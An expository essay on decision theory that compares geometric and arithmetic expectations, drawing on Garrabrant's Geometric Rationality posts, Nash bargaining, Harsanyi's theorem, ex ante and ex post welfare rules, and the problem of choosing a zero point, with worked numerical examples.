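# Choosing which uncertainties to average geometrically and which arithmetically

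## Two ways of averaging over what is uncertain

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them. Agents are usually people, though economists and philosophers also treat couples, firms and governments as agents. The orthodox rule is to list the ways each option might turn out, score how good each outcome would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. The agent then takes the option with the largest total.

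One can also multiply the numbers together, using the probabilities as exponents. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of eight posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant (2022) argued that people who think about rational choice add too often and multiply too rarely. He still saw a role for addition. An agent is typically uncertain about several things at once and could add across one kind of uncertainty while multiplying across another, so someone has to work out which method to use for each kind.

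### The two averages

Suppose an option can turn out in several ways x, each with probability P(x), and let f(x) be a non-negative number for how much of some good thing the agent then has. The arithmetic expectation, E, is the probability-weighted sum of the values:

E[f] = Σ P(x) · f(x)

The geometric expectation, G, is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its probability:

G[f] = Π f(x)^P(x)

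Σ means adding over all x, and Π means multiplying over all x. If there are n equally likely outcomes, E is their ordinary average and G is their geometric mean, the nth root of their product.

Suppose someone with no other money holds a gamble that pays 16 dollars with probability 3/4 and 1 dollar with probability 1/4. Here E is 12 + 0.25 = 12.25, and G is 16^(3/4) × 1^(1/4) = 8. If they can exchange the gamble for a certain 10 dollars, for which both averages are 10, they will keep the gamble if they maximize E and give it up if they maximize G. G can never exceed E, and the two are equal only if every outcome with nonzero probability has the same value. This is because G penalizes spread in the outcomes, while E depends only on their mean.

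Most of the gap between E and G comes from outcomes near zero. If the 1 dollar in the gamble is replaced by 1 cent, E falls from 12.25 to about 12.00, while G falls from 8 to about 2.5. If it is replaced by nothing, G is 0, as if the holder were certain to end up with nothing. A true zero has this effect however improbable it is, which causes trouble for the whole approach. A value merely close to zero is much less of a problem if it is unlikely enough. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of getting only 1 cent to an otherwise certain 16 dollars lowers G by less than a thousandth of a percent.

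All this follows because G depends on ratios. Doubling the value of an outcome that has probability 1/4 multiplies G by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, whether the value goes from 1 to 2 or from 16 to 32. But the step from 16 to 32 raises E by sixteen times as much as the step from 1 to 2.

For the same reason, units don't affect a geometric comparison, even if each outcome has its own. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes. Option A yields 4 in both, and option B yields 1 in the first and 12 in the second. B has the higher E (6.5 against 4), and A has the higher G (4 against about 3.5). Now measure only the second outcome in a currency worth ten times as much, so that the 4 becomes 0.4 and the 12 becomes 1.2. A now has the higher E, by 2.2 to 1.1, although only the unit has changed. Both values of G have shrunk by the same factor, the square root of ten, so A still has the higher G. The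 example is artificial, but some quantities have no common unit, the standard example being the satisfactions of two different people, and for these the property is very useful.

The ranking by G depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to every option's value under one outcome can reverse the ranking by G, but it leaves the ranking by E unchanged.

### The logarithm

Logarithms turn products into sums and exponents into multipliers, so one can also write the geometric expectation as

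G[f] = exp(E[ln f])

The exponential function is increasing. Whichever option has the largest expected logarithm therefore has the largest geometric expectation too, and "maximize G" and "maximize the expected logarithm" are the same instruction in different notation. (If a value is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, which matches a G of zero.)

Garrabrant nevertheless regards G as the basic notion and the logarithm as a detour. In *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), the third post of the series, he points out that nobody defines x times y as the exponential of ln x plus ln y, though the definition would be correct. He also notes that the geometric expectation of a sum of money is in dollars, whereas its expected logarithm is in "log dollars", and he says he doesn't know what a log dollar is. He thinks people learn the additive concept but never the multiplicative one, so they take logarithms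 to turn multiplicative problems into additive ones. They don't notice the difference when maximizing, because both quantities pick out the same option. He thinks this also explains why expected logarithms turn up in bargaining theory, betting, the scoring of forecasts and throughout information theory, since a pattern that is very simple in multiplicative notation looks elaborate in additive notation. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation* (2024) likewise separates "geometric averaging" from "logarithmic utility", because two mathematically equivalent rules can still express different intuitions.

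The choice between G and E matters very little when a formula contains only one average. Maximizing the geometric expectation of wealth leads to exactly the same choices as maximizing E of the logarithm of wealth, and valuing wealth logarithmically is consistent with orthodox theory. A formula departs from orthodox theory when it contains both averages, with G taken over quantities that are themselves arithmetic expectations. In general, such a formula cannot be reduced to a single E by assigning different values to the outcomes.

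### Utility and the independence axiom

Such a formula breaks with the orthodox theory, which derives utilities from preferences. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the measurement with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until the person no longer cares which to take. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, we can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1.

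One could equally well assign 1, 4 and 5. The preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps, but the zero and the unit are conventions. The preferences also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers might agree on every choice among holidays and lotteries over holidays, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

The measurement takes for granted that people judge a lottery by its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic reason for thinking that a rational agent would, in 1944. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximization of the expectation of some utility function if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

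- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p.

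Independence is the axiom that matters for the choice between adding and multiplying. It says that adding the same chance of C to both A and B should not change how the agent ranks them. The intuition is that if C happens, the choice between A and B made no difference, and if C does not happen, the agent faces A or B alone.

Many sensible people nevertheless violate the independence axiom. In a version of an example the economist Maurice Allais gave in the 1950s, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery of a hundred tickets, in which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Both options pay 2,400 dollars on the same 66 tickets. If those tickets pay nothing instead, the choice is between 34 tickets for 2,400 dollars and 33 tickets for 2,500, and many of the same people switch to the 2,500. Independence forbids this switch, because the only change was to a part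 that both options share. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change these preferences or the axiom should be abandoned.

### Bargaining

Multiplication has an older and more respectable home in the theory of bargaining. Two parties can do better together than apart and have to settle on one of several possible agreements. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities they would get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ what they get if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximizes

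(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than no deal. The disagreement point supplies the zero that the preferences left open. The unit takes care of itself, because doubling all of one party's utilities doubles the product for every agreement and so changes nothing. With two parties of equal weight, the product is the square of the geometric expectation of their gains, and the same agreement maximizes both. For parties of unequal weight, the weights become exponents, just as the probabilities do in G.

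Garrabrant interprets the formula as the choice of someone who must pick the agreement without knowing which of the parties they will be. This person calculates each party's expected utility, then takes the geometric expectation of those values across the parties they might be.

A small example shows how far this is from the orthodox theory. Ann and Ben must allot a single prize that they cannot divide. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Each gets 0 without it, or if they make no deal. Giving it to either of them for certain makes the product of their expected utilities 1 × 0 = 0. If Ann gets it with probability p, the product is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so they should toss a fair coin. Considered as a single agent, the pair strictly prefers the toss to either of its results. No agent that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can do that, because the expected utility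 of a toss is an average of the utilities of its two results and cannot be higher than both.

### Updating, or choosing a policy in advance

Suppose the coin lands heads, which under their plan means Ann gets the prize. Ben now proposes that they bargain again. He points out that in every world consistent with what they have seen, following the plan gives a product of 1 × 0 = 0, while a new toss would raise it to 1/4. If they accept this reasoning, they will keep tossing and nobody will ever get the prize. Sticking to the plan that was best before the toss gives Ann the prize.

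An agent that reasons as Ben does is updateful, meaning that it evaluates acts only in the worlds that fit its observations. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a map from possible observations to acts. It picks the policy that was best by its prior probabilities, before it had observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that rational agents choose this way.

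The distinction usually makes no practical difference. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and if each term depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the best policy consists of the best act in each case. This does not hold for Ann and Ben because their measure of a policy is a product of two totals, each taken over both heads and tails, and such a product does not split into separate terms for each observation. It also does not hold if someone else's conduct depends on the agent's policy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor asks for money after one coin result and would have paid out after the other only to an agent who hands the money over.

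### Where the question comes from

Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" as a loose name for techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of natural features of the world or the self. His list includes Nash bargaining, Kelly betting (staking money to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth), Thompson sampling (exploring by choosing each action with the probability one assigns to its being the best) and, "arguably", Bayesian updating. These techniques come from economics, gambling, machine learning and statistics, and their inventors were working on different problems.

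The idea predates the series. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* reports some very informal conjectures, made privately by Garrabrant, that a certain class of "nice" agents would treat their influence as a Kelly bettor treats money. Influence there had something to do with anthropics (reasoning about which observer one is) and acausal trade (cooperation between parties who cannot affect each other). Its author was incredulous at first, then found an argument for a similar claim that used a different notion of influence.

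Garrabrant's list of posts dates the first seven parts to 21–27 November 2022, one a day, and the last to 21 December. He had held the material back, hoping to give it a proper theoretical grounding. He published without one because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, and he thought the effective altruism community, which had close ties to FTX, needed the ideas immediately. In the last post he concedes that he does not have the mathematics and that several of the posts were propaganda that left out the flaws, and he singles out the question of where the zero points come from. He writes that he has no unified theory, only a reaction to a flawed one and a suggestion of where a better one might be found.

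The series does not settle which uncertainties an agent should average over geometrically and which arithmetically. There are four main candidates for geometric averaging. An agent may contain subagents, parts with beliefs or preferences of their own, and have to decide how much each gets. It may be unsure which empirical hypothesis is true, the case considered in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), or which moral theory is right. It may also not know which possible world it is in, and can then ask, as Garrabrant does in *Respecting your Local Preferences* (2022), whether a gain in one world makes up for a loss in another. His general scheme is to average arithmetically within small clusters of possibilities and geometrically across them. He calls the line between the two the AM-GM boundary and says that its place depends on context, but he gives no rule for drawing it.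 It is not yet known whether a principled rule exists, or whether averaging geometrically across possible worlds would make an agent act like an updateless one.

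## Putting one kind of average inside the other

In Garrabrant's scheme the geometric average is the default and arithmetic clusters are exceptions to it. Suppose that clusters divide up all the possibilities, and that P(C) is the probability that the true one lies in cluster C. The score of an option is then

Π E[f | C]^P(C)

where E[f | C] is the arithmetic average of f among the members of C alone, and Π multiplies over the clusters. Each cluster contributes a single number, so it makes no difference to the product how the members of a cluster divide their total. Garrabrant compares a cluster to one person whose parts may exploit each other, by which he means that they go for the largest total and don't care which of them gets it. In Nash bargaining the clusters are the parties.

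### Moving the boundary

Suppose an option yields 1, 4, 9 or 16 with equal probability. If each outcome is its own cluster, the score is the pure geometric expectation, about 4.90. If all four share one cluster, it is the arithmetic expectation, 7.5. Grouping 1 with 4 and 9 with 16 gives cluster averages of 2.5 and 12.5 and a score of about 5.59. Grouping 1 with 16 and 4 with 9 gives cluster averages of 8.5 and 6.5 and a score of about 7.43, which is near 7.5 because the geometric mean of two similar numbers is close to their arithmetic mean.

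Merging clusters never lowers the score of a fixed option. Let two clusters have probabilities a and b and averages m and n. Before the merger they contribute m^a × n^b to the product, and afterwards they contribute

((am + bn)/(a + b))^(a + b)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the arithmetic average of m and n, with weights proportional to a and b. Before the merger, the contribution was their geometric average with the same weights, raised to the same power a + b. An arithmetic average is never below the corresponding geometric one, so the merger either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. Successive mergers therefore take the score from pure G up to pure E.

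Merging clusters raises the scores of uneven options but doesn't change the score of a perfectly even one, so moving the boundary can change which option wins. An agent can't decide where the boundary belongs by looking for the highest score, because no other boundary gives a higher score than putting everything into one cluster.

Garrabrant warns against making the clusters too large or too small. If they are too large, one member can take everything. His example is the utility monster, a stock figure in objections to utilitarianism. It gets so much utility from every resource that giving it everything maximizes the arithmetic average over the monster and its neighbours.

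If the clusters are too small, he thinks an agent could end up taking actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize. This might happen if an agent has two actions, worth 3 units and 1 unit, and treats each of the four units as a separate party that wants only the action that would produce it. If the agent takes the better action with probability p, the geometric average of the parties' chances is p^(3/4) × (1 − p)^(1/4), which is largest at p = 3/4. The agent then takes the worse action a quarter of the time and expects 2.5 units, instead of the 3 it would get by always taking the better action.

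### Changing the order

Suppose now that there are two uncertainties, one about which person an agent speaks for and one about how a coin lands. Person i has weight wᵢ, and everyone agrees that world s has probability pₛ. Person i gets a positive value uᵢ(s) in world s.

Two arithmetic averages can change places, because both orders add up the same terms wᵢ · pₛ · uᵢ(s). Two geometric averages can too, because both orders multiply the same factors uᵢ(s)^(wᵢ·pₛ). One of each cannot. In general,

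G over people of E over chance ≥ E over chance of G over people

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values. There is also a direct proof. Write mᵢ for person i's expected value. In each world s,

Π (uᵢ(s)/mᵢ)^wᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(s)/mᵢ

since the left side is a geometric average and the right side an arithmetic average of the same numbers. Now take the expectation of both sides over worlds. The right side becomes Σ wᵢ · mᵢ/mᵢ, which is 1. The left side becomes E over chance of G over people, divided by Π mᵢ^wᵢ, and that divisor is G over people of E over chance. The ratio is therefore at most 1. It equals 1 only if uᵢ(s)/mᵢ is the same for everyone in every possible world, so that people's fortunes rise and fall in step.

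The fortunes of Ann and Ben, the pair who had one prize to allot, do the opposite. Let the prize be worth 1 to whoever gets it and let going without be worth 0.1. This time they can also split it, somewhat wastefully, in a way worth 0.4 to each. With equal weights, the scores are:

| | Ann gets the prize | Fair toss | Sure split |
|---|---|---|---|
| G over people of E over chance | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
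| E over chance of G over people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| E of E | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| G of G | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The toss gives Ann and Ben an expected 0.55 each, and the geometric average of 0.55 and 0.55 is 0.55. The other order takes the geometric average across Ann and Ben first, separately for each result of the toss. Either result leaves one person with 1 and the other with 0.1, for a geometric average of about 0.32, so the arithmetic average over the two results is also about 0.32.

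### What each order gives up

Welfare economists call a rule ex ante if it first works out each person's prospects and then compares them, as G over people of E over chance does. They call a rule ex post if it first evaluates each possible final distribution and then averages over chance, as E over chance of G over people does.

The ex ante rule violates independence. By symmetry, the pair is indifferent between Ann getting the prize and Ben getting it. Independence requires them to stay indifferent when each option is mixed half and half with Ben getting the prize. But the first mixture is a fair toss, which the rule values at 0.55, and the second is still Ben getting the prize, which it values at 0.32.

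The rule also violates a much weaker requirement, statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has the better result however things turn out. As a pair, Ann and Ben prefer the split to Ann winning and to Ben winning, yet they prefer the toss to the split. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, report that decision theorists regard statewise dominance as compelling, and many theories that drop independence keep it. The ex ante rule is therefore a more radical departure than its violation of independence alone suggests.

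The ex post rule satisfies independence, because it gives each outcome a fixed score and takes the expectation. But it violates the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Ann and Ben each expect 0.55 from the toss and 0.40 from the split, so both prefer the toss, but the ex post rule ranks the split higher.

That looks foolish in this example, but it looks much better in one from Mongin and Pivato. In their first gamble, a coin decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9. In the second, the amounts are 64 and 25. Both people prefer the first gamble because its expected value is 45, against 44.5 for the second. But the second nearly halves the gap between winner and loser, and averaging geometrically over people in each result favours it by 40 to 27. The choice has practical consequences too. Adler and Sanchirico, who favour the ex post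 approach, observed in 2006 that it typically leads to more spending on preventing epidemics, terrorist attacks and other dangers that threaten everyone slightly and then ruin a few.

The ex post rule doesn't always override unanimity. If Ann and Ben win or lose together, a fair toss between 1 and 0.1 for both scores 0.55, the same value each of them gives it. G of G scores the toss at only 0.32, so it ranks a certain 0.4 for each above the toss, though both prefer the toss. Marc Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that rules which satisfy statewise dominance, and respect unanimity both when nobody faces any risk and when everybody faces the same risk, rank options by the expected value of an equal level of utility. This is the level that would be as good, if everyone had it, as the actual distribution. The geometric average is such a level, since it counts 0.32 for each person as being as good as 1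 for one and 0.1 for the other.

The Pareto principle is less convincing when people disagree about the odds. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, A expects one event with probability 0.6 and B expects the opposite event with probability 0.6. A prospect gives each of them 20 if the event they think more likely occurs and takes 10 from them otherwise. Both expect to gain 8, but only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds, and it isn't obvious that a group should defer to such agreement. This objection doesn't affect Ann and Ben's case against the ex post rule, because they agree about the coin.

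E of E avoids both problems. It satisfies independence, and it ranks the toss above the split, as they do. But it ranks the toss no higher than giving the prize to Ann, so it does not account for the idea that Ben deserved a chance.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

No cleverer rule can keep both independence and the Pareto principle while making room for that thought. The economist John Harsanyi had shown as much by 1955. His theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences do as well, and that the group respects unanimity. Its conclusion is that the group's utility must have the form

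W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b

with positive weights a₁ to aₙ. The core of the argument is short. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, W can depend on a lottery only through the list of the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and by the axioms it averages W in the same proportions. A function that turns averages into averages like this is a weighted sum plus a constant. Respect for unanimous preferences then allows the weights to be positive.

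The theorem does not fix the weights, which, as Mongin and Pivato point out, change with the units used for each person's utility. One way to fix them is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) derived this rule from the requirement that parties can neither gain nor lose by randomizing, together with other standard axioms, and found that the Nash solution is not rational in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense. Because relative utilitarianism still adds utilities, a coin toss between Ann and Ben is still no better than giving Ann the prize.

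Peter Diamond based an objection on this in 1967. He compared a policy that gives one of two people a good for certain with a policy that tosses a coin for it, and held that the coin toss is better because it gives the other person a "fair shake". He concluded that expected utility theory should not bind social choices. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain that under independence only the final states matter, not the process that leads to them. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalizes Diamond's example and finds that even very weak notions of ex ante fairness contradict the independence axiom.

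Harsanyi first replied that social decisions should meet ordinary standards of rationality, to which Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are. Harsanyi's second reply, which is harder to dismiss, was that an earlier "great lottery of life" had determined who would be Ann and who would be Ben before the coin toss. If one counts that lottery, Ben has already had his chance. Harsanyi's companion theorem says that an observer with an equal chance of being anyone should, by the same axioms, maximize the plain average of everybody's utility.

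Grant and colleagues answered in 2010 that a lottery over who one is need not obey the same axioms as a lottery over what happens. By separating the two they obtained scores of the form

f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ)

where each Uᵢ is a person's expected utility and each fᵢ is an increasing function. If fᵢ is wᵢ times the logarithm, the sum is the logarithm of G over people of E over chance. Garrabrant's rule for people is therefore one member of a family that welfare economists already knew. What singles out the logarithm is that rescaling one person's utilities cannot change the ranking. His disagreement with orthodox theory is also the one between Grant's group and Harsanyi, over whether uncertainty about identity is just more uncertainty.

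Epstein and Segal replaced independence with two axioms. Under the first, a group that is indifferent between two lotteries over which its members disagree strictly prefers an even mixture to either. Under the second, mixture symmetry, a group that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between mixing them one-third to two-thirds and two-thirds to one-third, and likewise for other proportions. Together with continuity and the Pareto principle, these axioms imply that the group's score is a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. The equal-weight Nash product is quadratic for two people, u₁ × u₂, but cubic for three, and then it violates mixture symmetry. For example, the utilities (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8, but a mixture with a quarter of the first scores about 10.7 and a mixture with three quarters of it about 10.2. So one can accept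 Diamond's complaint, and even Epstein and Segal's axioms, without adopting the geometric average.

### When the group decides

The conflict also involves timing. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) considers rules that pick one allocation of utilities from each set of feasible allocations. It first proves that any such rule satisfying Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Linearity means, in effect, that it makes no difference whether the group decides before or after it learns which set of options it faces.

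His second theorem weakens linearity to concavity, which means that nobody does worse if the group decides early. It also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the group would not have chosen doesn't change its choice. Rules that meet these conditions and Pareto optimality are either utilitarian or egalitarian, where an egalitarian rule equalizes the parties' gains.

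The Nash solution is Pareto optimal and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must sometimes leave a party worse off for settling early. Suppose that Ann and Ben get nothing without a deal. With a deal, a coin toss determines the prize. On heads it is worth 1 but only Ben can use it, and on tails it is worth 1 to whichever of them gets it. If they wait for the coin to land, the Nash solution gives Ben the prize on heads and gives each of them a half chance of it on tails, so beforehand Ben's expectation is 3/4 and Ann's is 1/4. If they decide before the coin lands, the product of their expectations is largest when Ann gets the whole prize on tails. Each then expects 1/2, so Ben would rather wait. The utilitarian sum with equal weights is 1 whether they wait or not.

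A later paper, *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, keeps three of Nash's four axioms, replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity, and derives relative utilitarianism. Here too, requiring that timing matter less moves the rule back towards a sum.

### A single kind of average adds nothing

None of these violations comes from the geometric average on its own. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proved this for a very wide class of averages. Take any continuous, strictly increasing function f and define

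M_f[V] = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

M_f[V] applies f to the values, takes the ordinary expectation, and then applies the inverse of f to the result. It is the geometric expectation when f = ln and the harmonic expectation when f(V) = −1/V. An agent that maximizes M_f[V] also maximizes expected utility, with f(V) as its utility. Conversely, we can describe every von Neumann-Morgenstern agent as maximizing geometric expectation on a suitable scale of positive values.

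Adding more layers of the same average doesn't help, because in M_f of M_f the outer f cancels the inner f⁻¹, leaving one average over all the combinations. G of G over people and worlds is thus ordinary expected utility again, and cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its results. StrivingForLegibility therefore also reads the equivalence as an impossibility result: an agent that wants a coin toss for fairness needs more than one kind of average. In G of E, which is exp(E[ln(E[u])]), nothing cancels the logarithm between the two expectations.

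*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of utility* raises the objection that the phrase in its title makes no sense, because utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation an agent maximizes. This is correct if there is only one layer of averaging, but it doesn't apply to Garrabrant's definition in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. There, an agent has a probability distribution over several utility functions, takes the ordinary expectation of each over outcomes, and then takes the geometric expectation of the results across utility functions. If all the probability is on one utility function, the geometric step changes nothing and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. So Garrabrant's notion of rationality is weaker than the orthodox one, and he accepts that it means giving up independence.

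A rule must use both averages to depart from independence in this way, but using both is not enough. The ex post rule contains both a G and an E and still satisfies independence. The order of the averages also matters, and the reason is clearest when we compare the worlds one at a time.

### Which nestings are separable across worlds

A rule is separable across worlds if its ranking of two options depends only on the worlds in which they differ. The outer average can be over people or over chance, and each of the two averages can be E or G, which makes eight nestings.

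When the outer average is over chance, each world s has a score vₛ, which is an arithmetic or geometric average over the people in that world. If the outer average is arithmetic, the total is Σ pₛ · vₛ, and subtracting one option's total from another's cancels the terms for the worlds they share. If it is geometric, the total is Π vₛ^pₛ, and dividing one total by the other cancels the shared factors, as long as none of them is zero. All four nestings with chance outermost are separable. E over people of E over chance and G over people of G over chance are also separable, because two averages of the same kind can be swapped.

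The example of Ann and Ben shows that neither of the two remaining nestings is separable. Suppose they can choose who gets the prize if the coin lands heads, but somebody else has fixed who gets it if the coin lands tails.

- G over people of E over chance: if Ann has the prize on tails, giving Ben the prize on heads scores 0.55 and giving it to Ann scores 0.32. If Ben has it on tails, the ranking is the reverse.
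- E over people of G over chance: if Ann has the prize on tails, giving it to her on heads as well scores 0.55 and giving it to Ben scores 0.32. If Ben has it on tails, he should have it on heads too.

One nesting spreads the prize around and the other concentrates it, but in both cases the best choice on heads depends on what happens on tails. Separability therefore fails exactly when an average over people is outside an average of the other kind over worlds.

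After seeing heads, an agent with a separable rule can ignore tails, unless someone's behavior depends on the agent's policy. So taking a geometric average across individual worlds, with a fixed score for each, does not by itself make an agent act updatelessly.

An agent that draws the AM-GM boundary between clusters of worlds can safely update on observations that pick out whole clusters, but not in general on those that cut across them. Suppose four equally likely worlds form two clusters, {a, b} and {c, d}, with E inside each and G across them, and the agent learns that it is in a or c. One act yields 3 in both, and another yields 1 in a and 6 in c. If both acts would have yielded 1 in b and d, the first has the higher overall score, 2 against about 1.87. If both would have yielded 9 in b and still 1 in d, the second wins by about 4.18 to 3.46, although the agent already knows that it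 is not in b. If the observation had picked out a whole cluster, the other cluster would have multiplied both scores by the same factor and so would not have affected the ranking.

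## The zero point that a geometric average needs

The scores for Ann and Ben depend on the value assigned to going without the prize, which nobody has justified. Giving the prize to Ann outright scored 0 when that value was 0, and 0.32 when it was 0.1, although both scales can describe the same preferences.

### How the zero changes the ranking

Changing the unit multiplies every option's geometric expectation by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Adding a constant to every value can change the ranking, because it raises small values by a larger proportion than large ones and so favors options that have a low value in some outcome.

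Take two equally likely outcomes and the options X = (1, 9) and Y = (4, 5). Y has the larger product, 20 against 9, and X has the larger sum, 10 against 9. Now add 12 to every value. X becomes (13, 21), with a product of 273, and Y becomes (16, 17), with a product of 272, so the product now favours X. In general,

(x₁ + c)(x₂ + c) = x₁x₂ + c(x₁ + x₂) + c²

The last term is the same for every option. The middle term is c times the sum, so the sum counts for more as c grows. X's product is 11 lower and its sum is 1 higher, so the options tie at c = 11 and X ranks higher for any larger c.

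The table gives the sure value that is exactly as good as each option by the geometric average, converted back to the original scale:

| Added to every value | X = (1, 9) | Y = (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 4.46 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
| 12 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
| 100 | 4.92 | 4.50 |

If the zero is set at X's lower value, X is worth no more than that value, but if the zero is far below it, X is worth nearly its arithmetic average of 5. Merging clusters also raises a score from G to E, so an agent has two separate ways to reduce a geometric average's penalty for unevenness. Deciding to multiply therefore doesn't settle how much unevenness matters.

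Alfred Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* uses a Taylor expansion to derive the general result that maximizing G and maximizing E lead an agent to accept nearly the same gambles when every possible gain and loss is small compared with what the agent already has. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, the last post in Garrabrant's series, applies this result to a donor who wants the effective altruism movement to have money and thinks the movement's total should be averaged geometrically. Since the movement has plenty of money whatever this donor does, the donor might conclude that they should maximize their own expected wealth arithmetically and give it away. Garrabrant replies that the donor is wrong to treat the rest of the money as fixed, because many donors reason alike and their decisions, and therefore their losses, may be correlated.

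### Vetoes and false gains

In bargaining, it is reasonable for a single zero to make the whole product zero, since a party that gains nothing has no reason to sign. This is harder to defend when the average is taken over the possible outcomes of a gamble. Harwood compares a gamble that has a 1% chance of human extinction and a 99% chance of doubling the population with one that has the odds reversed. Both have a geometric average population of zero, so the rule ranks them equally. His 2024 essay *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* adds that a careful reasoner never gives any event a probability of exactly zero. Every real option would then have some chance of a zero, so all of them would tie.

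Harwood replaces the zero with a small number ε and checks which option scores higher as ε shrinks. If the two options have extinction probabilities p and q, the ratio of their scores contains the factor ε^(p−q), which outweighs everything else unless p and q are equal. The agent therefore picks the option with the lowest chance of extinction and uses the other outcomes only to break ties. It would accept the certain loss of 99.9% of the population to avoid an extinction risk of 10^−100000. No probability of extinction is small enough to make it indifferent, which violates the continuity axiom. Keeping ε at some modest value instead would amount to choosing a different zero point.

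Garrabrant's nesting makes vetoes rarer. It takes the expected value (E) over chance first and then the geometric average (G) over people, so a person can veto only an option that gives them an expected value of zero. This helps with an example that Harwood takes from Joe Carlsmith, in which a thousand people will die unless someone acts. One option saves one person, picked at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving everyone. The geometric average of the number saved is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, so a plain geometric rule selects the first, although it gives each person a 0.1% chance of survival instead of 1%. The nested rule takes the geometric average of each person's chance of survival, which is 0.001 for the first option and 0.01 for the second, so it selects the second, which all thousand people would also choose.

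Values below zero cause a different problem. If one deal leaves Ann at −2 and Ben at −3, the product is (−2) × (−3) = 6, which beats the product of 2 from a deal that gives them gains of 1 and 2. With unequal weights the exponents are fractions, and a negative number raised to a fraction is often not a real number. Bargaining theorists avoid this by excluding any option that leaves a party below the disagreement point. This rules out a deal that puts Ben even slightly below zero, however much Ann would gain. If every option puts somebody below zero, no options remain. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, therefore wants the zero to describe an achievable "default world", so that some option gives everyone at least zero.

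Replacing each utility u with e^u would make all the numbers positive, but the agent would then be back to maximizing E.

### Money and other natural quantities

Garrabrant's loose definition of geometric rationality refers to natural features of the world. One has to decide which sum to average even with money, which seems to have an obvious zero. A reader of *The Geometric Expectation* asked about a coin flip that pays 1 cent or 100 dollars. The geometric average of the winnings is 1 dollar, which is absurdly low. If the reader already has 1,000 dollars and averages total wealth instead, the result is 1,048.81 dollars, so the flip adds 48.81 dollars, close to its arithmetic average of about 50 dollars. Another reader answered that one maximizes the whole bank account rather than the addition to it.

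That is sensible advice for a gambler whose stakes come out of the account, but it doesn't explain why the account is the right total. Someone with 1,000 dollars in the bank and thirty years of salary ahead is still far from ruin after losing the 1,000, while someone deep in debt is below zero before betting anything.

Counting lives leads to the same difficulty. In one of Harwood's examples, the last two million people of a planet leave in two equal fleets, which then lose contact. Debris endangers 500,000 people in one fleet. Their captain can save 40,000 of them for certain or take a 10% chance of saving them all. If the other fleet has perished, the geometric average number of human survivors is 540,000 for the safe choice and about 536,000 for the gamble. If the other fleet is intact, the figures are 1,540,000 and about 1,544,000. Under the geometric average, the captain's decision therefore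 depends on the fate of people hundreds of light years away whom he cannot affect. E favours the gamble in both cases.

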